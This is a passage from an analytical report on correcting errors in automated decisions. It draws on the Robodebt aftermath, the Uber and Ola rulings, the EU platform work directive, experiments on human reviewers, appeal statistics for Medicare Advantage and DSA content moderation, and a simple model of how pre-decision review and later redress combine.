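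Two years and eight months passed between Carney's first ruling and the minister's announcement. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews in the first online phase and 928,751 in the two later phases, which began in early 2017. About four-fifths of the reviews therefore took place after the scheme's problems had become obvious.

### Refunds and compensation

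A class action began on the day of the minister's announcement. Information Age's *Robodebt a massive failure of government automation* reports that the government had billed 433,000 people for $1.73 billion. About 381,000 of them had paid more than $750 million in total, according to The New Daily.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | The government promises to refund 470,000 debts |
| June 2020 | The scheme closes |
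| June 2021 | The Federal Court approves a settlement worth about 1.8 billion dollars, mostly refunds and cancelled debts |
| June 2026 | The court approves a further 548.5 million dollars |
| September 2026 | Parliament passes a law on the tax treatment of the new payments |

Unlike hundreds of tribunal rulings, the class action helped people who had never challenged their debts. But the first settlement included only 112 million dollars beyond the refunds and cancelled debts, and the parties reached it before the Royal Commission uncovered what officials knew. Lawyers later appealed successfully. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), the second settlement provides 475 million dollars for about 125,000 people, an average of 3,800 dollars each. The class actions have cost the government more than 2.4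 billion dollars.

The new payments will be exempt from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, so they should not reduce any benefits that recipients still get. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) page shows that Parliament passed the law in a week. One dispute remains, over money for the company that financed the case. The company appealed in August, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

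Compensation came too late for some people. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme. The Commission knew of a third death that appeared to result from a letter under the scheme, and was confident there had been others. Such deaths sometimes led the department to review the person's file, but not the scheme.

### What the government changed afterwards

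The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes that would make it harder to confine a ruling to one person:

- The department should identify tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and bring them to the attention of senior officials.
- The new tribunal should publish first-level decisions that involve significant conclusions of law.
- The department should generally not collect a debt while someone disputes it.
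- A public body should have the power to audit automated decisions for fairness and bias.
- People should be able to learn in plain language how an automated process works, and independent experts should have access to its rules.

In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. It promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and committed to replacing the tribunal. But in March 2026 Chaney, a member of parliament, was still calling for such a framework in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (Chaney, 2026), a response to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission had examined only whether the people referred to it had acted corruptly in 2015, 2017 and 2018 (NACC, 2026), so its inquiry could not settle how officials should check automated decisions in future.

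Publishing rulings would probably have helped most. If Carney's decision had been public in March 2017, the next recipient could have cited it and journalists could have asked why the department was ignoring it. Publication would still have depended on people coming forward, and most of those in the pilot had not answered the first letter. An independent auditor would not have needed them to come forward, and could have found the error by comparing a few hundred averaged debts with payroll records before the department sent most of its letters.

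Carney (2026) now suggests, in *Carney Public Lecture 2025*, that governance measures mainly outside the law may deal better than legal redress with systemic injustice in social services. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) tests a later Australian initiative on automated decisions by examining how people would discover the automation, how they could have a flawed decision reviewed, and how one review would lead to systemic action.

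The EU AI Act also does not expressly require a deployer that reverses one decision to look for others with the same fault. Repeated reversals might trigger the deployer's duty to report a risk and suspend use, but an agency that treats each reversal as an isolated mistake, as the Australian department did, could avoid triggering that duty for years.

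## Platform work: the Uber and Ola rulings and a directive that requires both safeguards

Platform work is paid work, such as driving passengers or delivering meals, that a company organises through an app or website. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The platforms' software assigns jobs, sets pay and can block a worker's account, which immediately cuts off the income from that app.

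Dutch courts have examined whether anyone at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola really reviewed automated decisions about drivers. The EU has since adopted a directive that requires platforms to provide both human oversight and redress. The directive also requires a platform that has infringed a worker's rights to prevent similar decisions in future.

### Four drivers and a two-person review

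Uber accused four drivers of fraud, three in the UK and one in Portugal, and deactivated their accounts. It told all four that the decision was final but told only one what the alleged fraud was, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati.

The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. They relied on the same GDPR rights as the applicants in the credit-scoring cases, so Uber owed them an explanation of the logic involved if software alone had made the decisions. Uber replied that people had made them. The Dutch law firm De Clercq summarises the process Uber described:

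1. Software detects activity that could be fraudulent and sends a signal to a specialised team.
2. The team investigates the facts, using internal protocols and its own experience.
3. Uber deactivates the account only if two members of the team agree.

As written, this is stricter than the AI Act's requirements for most high-risk systems. Article 14 requires a check by two people only for remote biometric identification.

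The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account in March 2021. According to *March 2021*, a WageIndicator case summary, the judge reasoned that there had been human intervention because two employees had made the final decision. The drivers therefore could not demand an explanation of automated decisions.

A month later, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate a group of drivers, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. The second ruling does not contradict the first, because it was a default judgment. Uber had not appeared in court, so the judge never tested its account of the reviews.

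### What the Court of Appeal wanted to see

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the March 2021 ruling on the four drivers. The employees who supposedly reviewed the cases belonged to a risk team in Kraków. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that there had been no personal contact with the drivers. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act", as translated by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. It therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions.

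The two courts disagreed mainly about what counts as evidence. The District Court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, but that shows only what employees are supposed to do. If two people had examined a driver's account, Uber should have been able to say which trips they looked at, which innocent explanations they considered and why they rejected them. The lack of contact with drivers also matters, because reviewers can miss an innocent explanation if they don't ask. When software detects that a driver took a long route, for example, the driver is the one who knows that the police had closed the bridge.

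The drivers had asked for information, so the court did not decide whether they had committed fraud. It also considered that Uber had already told one driver enough about why the software had flagged the account.

The court ruled on two related cases the same day. According to WageIndicator, drivers in one case asked Uber how it matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their average ratings. In the other, drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor of Uber, asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) had described the District Court's Ola ruling as the first in the Netherlands to recognise a right to an explanation of the logic behind a fully automated decision.

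The Court of Appeal went further and largely granted the drivers' requests in all three cases, according to Metikoš's scholarly commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023). Across the cases, the activities that met the test for automated decisions included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and deactivating accounts, according to a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The court thus treated a score as a decision eight months before the CJEU did so in the SCHUFA case.

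A person can review a deactivation before it takes effect, but can't realistically review every ride offer, which may last only seconds. The people overseeing ride allocation have to look for patterns instead, such as whether drivers who refuse badly paid trips later receive fewer offers. A driver who sees only his own offers would struggle to notice such a pattern, even with a strong right to complain.

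### Compliance, a fine and a collective action

The Court of Appeal rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber nevertheless kept relying on trade secrecy. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports that the company also kept arguing that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

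In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order to explain its decisions to two of the drivers. It ordered the company to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of delay. ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case, reported in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests.

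A separate complaint led to a much larger penalty. In 2020 a French human rights association complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because of Uber's headquarters, and in August 2026 it fined the company 824.99 million euros for incidents between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in two kinds of decision:

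- temporary deactivations for suspected fraud;
- temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

Uber disputes part of this, saying that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one reason, so it does not show how many drivers lost income over the whole period. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the practices and appealed.

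None of the fine goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. The Dutch foundation WIE International has already summoned Uber to court over automated pay and ride allocation, on behalf of drivers in seven countries. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, cites a provisional estimate by the consultancy Oxera that hourly earnings had fallen for 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset, with an average loss of 7,508 euros a year. The foundation commissioned this estimate and no court has tested it, but the data came from drivers' access requests. Individual requests can therefore provide evidence of a systematic error, if an organisation collects the answers and has the money to analyse them.

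### Redress as a test of whether oversight took place

By requesting information after the decision, the four drivers exposed the weakness of Uber's human review before it, without having to prove what any employee had been thinking. Under the GDPR, the duty to explain depended on whether software alone had made the decision. Uber therefore had a reason to claim that people had decided, which gave the court a reason to check. Uber held the records and was best placed to prove that real reviews had taken place, but it did not convince the court.

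Companies that expect courts to ask for evidence of real reviews have a good reason to record what their reviewers do. But some may instead produce more convincing paperwork, for instance by having employees choose from a list of standard reasons.

The result also depends on how closely the court examines the company's claims. Of the two courts that considered the same procedure, the one that accepted the company's description of it found nothing wrong. The drivers needed an appeal, two more years and the support of a union and a non-profit organisation to get a different ruling. Even then, they learned only that nobody had reviewed their cases properly, not what a proper review would have concluded.

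An explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act could serve a similar purpose once the right is usable, since the deployer may have to describe how its employee used the output. Much of the software that platforms use could count as high-risk, because Annex III covers AI systems for allocating tasks and for decisions on ending work relationships. But the duty to explain under Article 86 does not depend on whether a human reviewed the decision, so a court could order an explanation without deciding whether the review was real.

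As in credit scoring, the GDPR test also has the side effect that proof of a careful review would have removed the drivers' right to an explanation of the logic.

### What the directive requires before a decision

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) largely removes this side effect, because its rules cover decisions that an automated system makes or supports. The rules apply whether or not the system counts as AI, so they would cover a platform that used a simple formula to block accounts, much as the Australian government used one to calculate debts. Most of the directive's rules on automated management also protect self-employed workers.

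Under Article 10 of the directive, the platform must oversee how individual decisions affect workers and evaluate those effects at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives. It needs enough staff with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no comparable protection, although an employee who fears for her job is unlikely to override the system often.

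If the oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination, or shows that decisions infringed workers' rights, the platform must change the system or stop using it where appropriate. For example, an evaluation could show that the software blocks drivers from one district twice as often as drivers from other districts.

Article 10(5) also requires a human being to make the most serious decisions: whether to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. This includes temporary suspensions, which Uber had left to software, according to the Dutch regulator. The rule makes no exception for emergencies, so if a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver is drunk, somebody must be on duty to block the account. Keeping someone on duty costs money, but a person can decide within minutes.

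The Uber case illustrates a weakness in Article 10(5), which requires a human decision but does not say that it must be meaningful. Two employees who confirm every signal from the fraud software would arguably comply with the literal text. A court could reject that reading by following the reasoning of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, and the duty to provide enough competent staff supports that approach.

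### What workers can demand afterwards

Article 11 gives the worker several rights in sequence:

- **Explanation.** The platform must explain any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported, and name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts and reasons.
- **Written reasons.** For serious decisions, such as blocking an account or refusing payment, the worker must receive the reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect.
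- **Review.** The worker or a representative can ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks.
- **Correction.** If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must rectify it. If this is impossible, it must offer adequate compensation. In either case, it must take steps to avoid such decisions in future.

With the written reasons, workers don't need to know that there is something to ask about. All four Uber drivers would have learned, on the day they lost their accounts, what they had allegedly done.

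The deadline for correction is less clear. Article 11(3) gives the platform two weeks from "the adoption of the decision". If this means the original decision, a driver who asks for a review on day 10 may receive a reply on day 24, after the deadline has passed. Counting from the outcome of the review would make more sense, but the text does not clearly say so. National laws could settle the point.

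Article 11 is titled "Human review", but it does not require a different person to conduct the review, so a driver's request could end up with the employee who blocked the account. But the driver can also go to court. Article 18 requires access to effective and impartial dispute resolution, and Article 21 lets courts order platforms to disclose evidence, even if it is confidential. This should make it harder for a company to rely on trade secrecy for months, as Uber did.

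| | Who acts | Deadline | Power to reverse | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive, Article 10 | The platform's overseers, and a human who decides on suspension or termination | Before a suspension or termination; evaluation at least every two years | Overseers can override automated decisions | Through Article 18, if the platform infringes the worker's rights |
| Directive, Article 11 | The worker asks, and the platform explains and reviews | Reasons by the day the decision takes effect; reply to a review request within two weeks | The platform must rectify a decision that infringes rights | Yes, if rectification is impossible |
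| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider designs the system for oversight by the deployer's staff | None for reviewing a decision | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output | None |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority | None | None over the individual decision | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person asks and the deployer explains | None | None | None |

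Data protection authorities enforce the directive's rules on automated management where those rules concern data protection. They can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit, which is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

The directive covers only work performed in the EU, so three of the four Uber drivers would have had no rights under it. Article 11 also excludes "business users" as defined in a 2019 regulation on online platforms. These may include self-employed drivers who offer rides to consumers, though the 2019 regulation has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints. A driver's right to a reply within two weeks may therefore depend on whether he is really an employee.

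The directive also helps with that question. Where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, the law must presume an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise.

### Four countries on time

Member states had to transpose the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before it expired, Simet and Bacciarelli named three of them: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), on the Hungarian news site 444. At the start of December, about half of the other countries were debating bills, and France was still drafting one.

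The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively". A directive binds member states, so until they transpose it, workers generally cannot enforce it against a private company. A driver in Paris whose account Uber blocks this month must still rely mainly on the GDPR and existing French law.

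Platform companies have objected mainly to the presumption of employment, which they say threatens the flexibility that many drivers and couriers value. The concern is serious for people who work a few hours a week alongside another job, although a platform can rebut the presumption where workers are genuinely independent. Flexibility is a weaker argument against the rules on human decisions and written reasons, because drivers can choose their own hours and still be told why they lost their accounts. Uber said in its disputes that it already had human reviews and ways to contest a suspension. If so, these rules should require little more of it than keeping proof.

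Unions, by contrast, warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws when they transpose the directive, Stawiska reports. Under Article 26, the directive is not a valid reason to reduce workers' general level of protection, but a government could present a cut as an unrelated reform.

In Germany, the dispute is also about who employs couriers when food delivery platforms use subcontractors. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, wants platforms to employ couriers directly, and *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labour. The directive only requires member states to give subcontracted workers the same level of protection. That may be difficult because a courier's formal employer may be a small firm that doesn't control the app or know why it blocked her account.

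## How many wrong decisions each safeguard corrects

The platform work directive requires both a human decision and a later review, but we can't tell from a legal duty how many errors people find. Experiments give some idea of how well reviewers catch wrong outputs before a decision. Large appeal systems in US health insurance and on social media show how often people contest a decision and win.

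### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The experiment closest to the AI Act comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a job or a loan (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

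The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they knew. In February 2023 they had 528 members of the public add up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job. The same people received a small loan that tripled in value and decided how much to give back, as a stand-in for repaying a bank. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

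That summer each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a mark for each characteristic, so participants could see that a woman had lost points for being a woman.

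| Advice | Effect on gender | Effect on nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Participants favoured women | Participants favoured Germans |
| Fair model | The preference for women disappeared | The bias did not shrink |
| Generic model | Participants favoured men | Participants favoured Germans |

Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, despite the warning and the visible marks. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

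Participants often overrode the system, though. Even when one applicant had a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias. But frequent overriding doesn't show that reviewers catch the system's errors, since a reviewer who overrides at random is as likely to reject good advice as bad. In this study, the system's weak influence was still enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men.

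The reviewers made the results worse in some respects. Most would have earned significantly more by always following their model, whichever one they had, and reviewers with a model earned no more than those without one. Reviewers with the fair model overrode it partly to favour the kind of applicant they preferred, which reintroduced a nationality bias that the model had been built to avoid.

The study does not show what share of errors reviewers catch. One reason is that the generic models discriminated but were more accurate than the fair ones, at about 91–92% against 85%. An employer might therefore count an override as a mistake where a discrimination lawyer would count it as a correction. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* raises this difficulty about oversight in general. The setting was also artificial, because adding up numbers stood in for a job.

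Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why they intervened so poorly. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override, and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. A deployer could change all of these conditions without modifying the software.

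### Other tests of reviewers

In a University of Washington experiment presented in October 2025, human reviewers also mirrored racial bias in AI recommendations, even when the bias was moderate. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that 528 people in the US screened applicants for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, using simulated AI recommendations with varying levels of bias. Moderate bias is probably harder for an overseer to detect, because each recommendation looks plausible by itself.

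Evidence from real cases is scarcer. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) cites a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. The board randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for a quality review. Ames and colleagues (2019) found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often cases were sent back on appeal. No AI was involved, and a case can be sent back for reasons a reviewer could not have foreseen. Still, the study covered trained reviewers working on real files, and the random selection makes the comparison unusually free of selection bias.

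Reviewers may still catch some errors, and they may do much better where the file contradicts the AI's output, as when a bank statement shows that an applicant has repaid a debt. But a deployer that wants to rely on its reviewers has good reason to measure what they catch, for example by adding known errors to the cases they review.

### Whether explanations help people find errors

Much of the research on explanations measures how fair a process feels. Yurrita and colleagues' 2023 experiment, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared the effects of explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision. According to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, but there was no evidence that human oversight did.

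People can feel fairly treated whether or not a safeguard corrects errors, so this is not evidence that redress corrects more errors than oversight. A bank could offer an appeal form that makes applicants feel respected and then reject every appeal. An overseer could also correct hundreds of decisions by repairing a faulty rule without telling applicants, so no one would feel more fairly treated.

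Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argued that researchers should study explanations in relation to the right to contest a decision, rather than as ends in themselves. She proposed explanations that also cover why an organisation built a system and chose to use it. Besides learning that a gap in employment had lowered her score, the loan applicant might then learn that the bank had decided to treat all months without wages alike, and she could object to that decision. Yurrita did not test whether such explanations lead to more corrections. The 2025 paper still deals with perceptions, as its title indicates.

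The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives some more direct evidence, though only about reviewers. Participants saw which characteristics had raised or lowered each grade, and this did not make them discount the biased advice. But every group that had a model also had these explanations, so we can't tell whether people would have done better or worse without the explanations.

A more useful experiment would plant errors in decisions about people, give those people different explanations, and count how many errors they notice, contest and get corrected.

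### Denials of care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are health plans that private insurers run within Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance, and some insurers use AI to review requests. The figures below cover all denials, whether or not the insurer used AI.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy organisation KFF, has the most complete data. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore led to roughly 380,000 full or partial reversals, or about 9% of all denials.

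KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025. This figure covers only the six largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it does not show a decline from the earlier 80.7%. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that reports reversing 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

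The figures for care after a hospital stay show how misleading a reversal rate can be. They come from 19 insurers in June 2024, and the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published them in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) adds the shares appealed. The last column is the product of the two before it.

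| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Patients denied care in a nursing facility won their appeals far more often than those denied care in a long-term care hospital, but they appealed half as often. In all three groups, more than four out of five denials remained in place.

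The inspector general took the 95% as a sign that some patients had been refused care they needed, and was concerned about the denials nobody had appealed. It found patterns that a single patient could not have seen. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the nursing facility requests, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials that were appealed. Insurers and their contractors refused 40% of such requests from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% of those from everyone else.

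Not every reversal means that the first decision was wrong on the information available. The doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal. KFF also points out that an insurer may reverse a denial for strategic reasons. If the insurer upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. In two other US insurance markets, which have no such automatic review, insurers reversed 47% and 43% of appealed denials. This loose comparison suggests that people win more often when the organisation expects an outsider to check its decision.

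### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

In an invented example, an insurer denies 1,000 requests, 100 patients appeal and 80 of them win. We learn about 80 errors but almost nothing about the 900 denials that no one appealed. The insurer's error rate could be anywhere from 8%, if all 900 were right, to 98%, if all were wrong. The 80% success rate covers only the patients who appealed, who are likely to have had better cases, more help or more at stake than the rest.

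For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), experts examined a random sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued during one week in June 2019. HHS OIG found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. More than 80% of appeals succeeded that year.

The two figures are compatible. Out of every 100 denials in 2019, patients appealed about 7.5 and won about 6. If 13 of the 100 were wrong, and the 6 successful appeals were all among them, then 7 wrong denials remained, nearly all among the 92 or so that nobody appealed. The error rate among unappealed denials would have been about 8%, a tenth of the appellants' success rate. But because so many denials went unappealed, slightly more than half of all the wrong ones would still have stood. This is a rough estimate, since the sample and the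 appeals data don't cover exactly the same denials. If some reversals rested on new documents, even more of the original errors went uncorrected.

In a formal model by Agarwal and colleagues, who work for Meta, the number of reversals gives a minimum for the number of wrong decisions, but not an estimate. If R is the number of reversals and ε is the share that overturned correct decisions, for example out of goodwill, then at least (1 − ε)R decisions were wrong. In their example, a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals. If every reversal corrected a real error, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. A platform that had promised to keep that share below 3% would have broken its promise, unless more than 36.2% of the reversals overturned correct removals.

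The minimum holds no matter who appeals, because wrong decisions that people don't appeal can only mean the true number is higher. The method can therefore show that a system performs badly, but never that it performs well. A company could also lower its count by rejecting more appeals, so a fall in reversals doesn't prove improvement.

### Appeals against platforms' moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users contest a platform's decision about their posts or accounts, first with the platform and then before an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

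The reversal rate looks higher in the latest half-year. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post by Maynard that adds up the platforms' own reports, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome in the second half of 2025. Platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of these cases. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search disclosed no outcomes for its 17.8 million complaints.

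*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counts 630 million statements of reasons from eight large platforms in the same half-year, one for each moderation decision. TikTok filed 169 million of them and decided 15.4 million complaints, equal to about 9% of its moderation decisions. Given its reversal rate, it reversed roughly 4% of its moderation decisions. By the same calculation, complaints to YouTube equalled about 14% of its moderation decisions, and it reversed little more than 1% of those decisions.

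These percentages show the order of magnitude at best. A complaint decided in December may concern a post removed in June, and people can also complain about content that a platform left online. Trujillo and colleagues found substantial inconsistencies in all eight platforms' data and advise using the data with caution.

YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it is stricter with complaints. Maynard reports that YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions in six months for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded. Some of these may have been deserved, but the risk of suspension could deter users with valid complaints.

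The design of the appeal also matters. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta's appeal system made it hard for users to explain why they disagreed or to send evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied a breach. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made commitments from Meta binding, and the company now has four months to simplify its procedures, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). If a bank's appeal form had no room for an explanation, an applicant could not use it to tell the bank that the debt in her file belonged to someone else.

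Very few users take their dispute to an independent body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Of the disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform, but users who go this far are even less typical than those who complain to the platform. The number of disputes is probably growing. The Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe alone received 43,000 in the year through September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The centre says that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content it needs to review.

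### A simple model of the two safeguards

A short formula shows how the two safeguards combine. The share of errors left standing is

(1 − d)(1 − n·c·s)

where d is the share of errors that reviewers catch before the decision. Of the people whose wrong decisions get past the reviewers, n is the share who are notified, c the share of those notified who challenge the decision, and s the share of challengers who succeed.

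Suppose a bank's scoring system produces 500 wrong refusals a year, with d = 0.4, n = 0.6, c = 0.1 and s = 0.8. These figures are invented.

| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 500 |
| Reviewers catch | 200 | 0 |
| Wrong refusals | 300 | 500 |
| Applicants notified | 180 | 300 |
| Applicants who challenge | 18 | 30 |
| Applicants who succeed | about 14 | 24 |
| Errors left standing | about 286 | 476 |

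If the bank abolishes the review, the 200 errors that reviewers used to catch go through, and redress corrects about ten of them. Redress corrects so few because an applicant has to be notified, challenge the refusal and succeed, and the shares for these three steps multiply. To correct 200 errors through redress alone, with n and s unchanged, 83% of notified applicants would have to challenge their refusals. If the bank notified everyone, 50% would be enough.

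Other numbers can reverse the result. c should be the share of people with a *wrong* decision who challenge it, and they may well appeal more often than people whose decisions were correct. In the rough estimate for Medicare Advantage in 2019, appeals corrected up to 6 of every 13 wrong denials (46%), compared with less than 5% in the invented example. Unlike loan applicants, those patients have doctors who know what treatment they need and can appeal for them. Redress that works that well could correct more errors than reviewers as ineffective as those in the experiments.

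The formula also assumes that the errors reviewers miss are as likely to be challenged as any others. Suppose half of the 500 errors are false entries that applicants can recognise and half come from a hidden rule. One in five notified applicants with a false entry challenges it, and nobody challenges the rule, so c is still 0.1 on average. Redress corrects only 5 more errors if the 200 that reviewers catch are all false entries, but 24 more if they all come from the hidden rule. The bank therefore corrects more errors overall when reviewers look for the ones applicants can't recognise.

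### What the model leaves out

These figures count a correction in full even if it comes too late to help. In Medicare Advantage, an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, according to KFF. Some patients can't wait that long without harm. If half of the bank's 14 successful applicants hear too late to use the loan, redress has helped only 7.

The averages also don't show who benefits. Suppose half of the bank's applicants challenge 18% of their refusals and the other half, who have less time or speak the language less well, challenge 2%. The average is still 10% and redress still corrects about 14 errors, but 13 of them are in the first group. Agarwal and colleagues likewise note that a check based on appeals gives less protection to people who appeal less.

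Reviewers can add errors as well as remove them. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a year, 9,500 of them right, and reviewers wrongly change 2% of the right ones, they create 190 new errors, nearly cancelling out the 200 they caught. Although the law focuses on automation bias, this possibility deserves as much attention, given the Joint Research Centre's results.

The last omission understates how many errors redress can correct. A single successful challenge might reveal that the bank treats parental leave as unemployment. If the bank then reopened 100 other refusals based on the same rule, redress would correct about 114 errors instead of 14, and the fault would not recur the following year. But the bank would have to look for those other cases, and in Robodebt the department lost hundreds of appeals and kept averaging incomes.

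## When courts accept a later hearing in place of an earlier one

Long before anyone used AI to score applicants, courts had to decide whether a public authority must hear a person before making a decision that harms her, or may hear her afterwards. American and European judges have both accepted later hearings, but only under certain conditions. The AI Act's safeguards can be measured against those conditions.

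The comparison has limits. The rulings bind mainly public bodies, so a benefits agency may have to follow them where a private bank does not. They also concern hearings, in which the affected person presents her case to the decision-maker. Under Article 14, the deployer's staff oversee the AI system and may never speak to her.

### Goldberg v. Kelly: a hearing before welfare stops

In the late 1960s, New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments, or were about to, without a prior hearing. The city then introduced this procedure:

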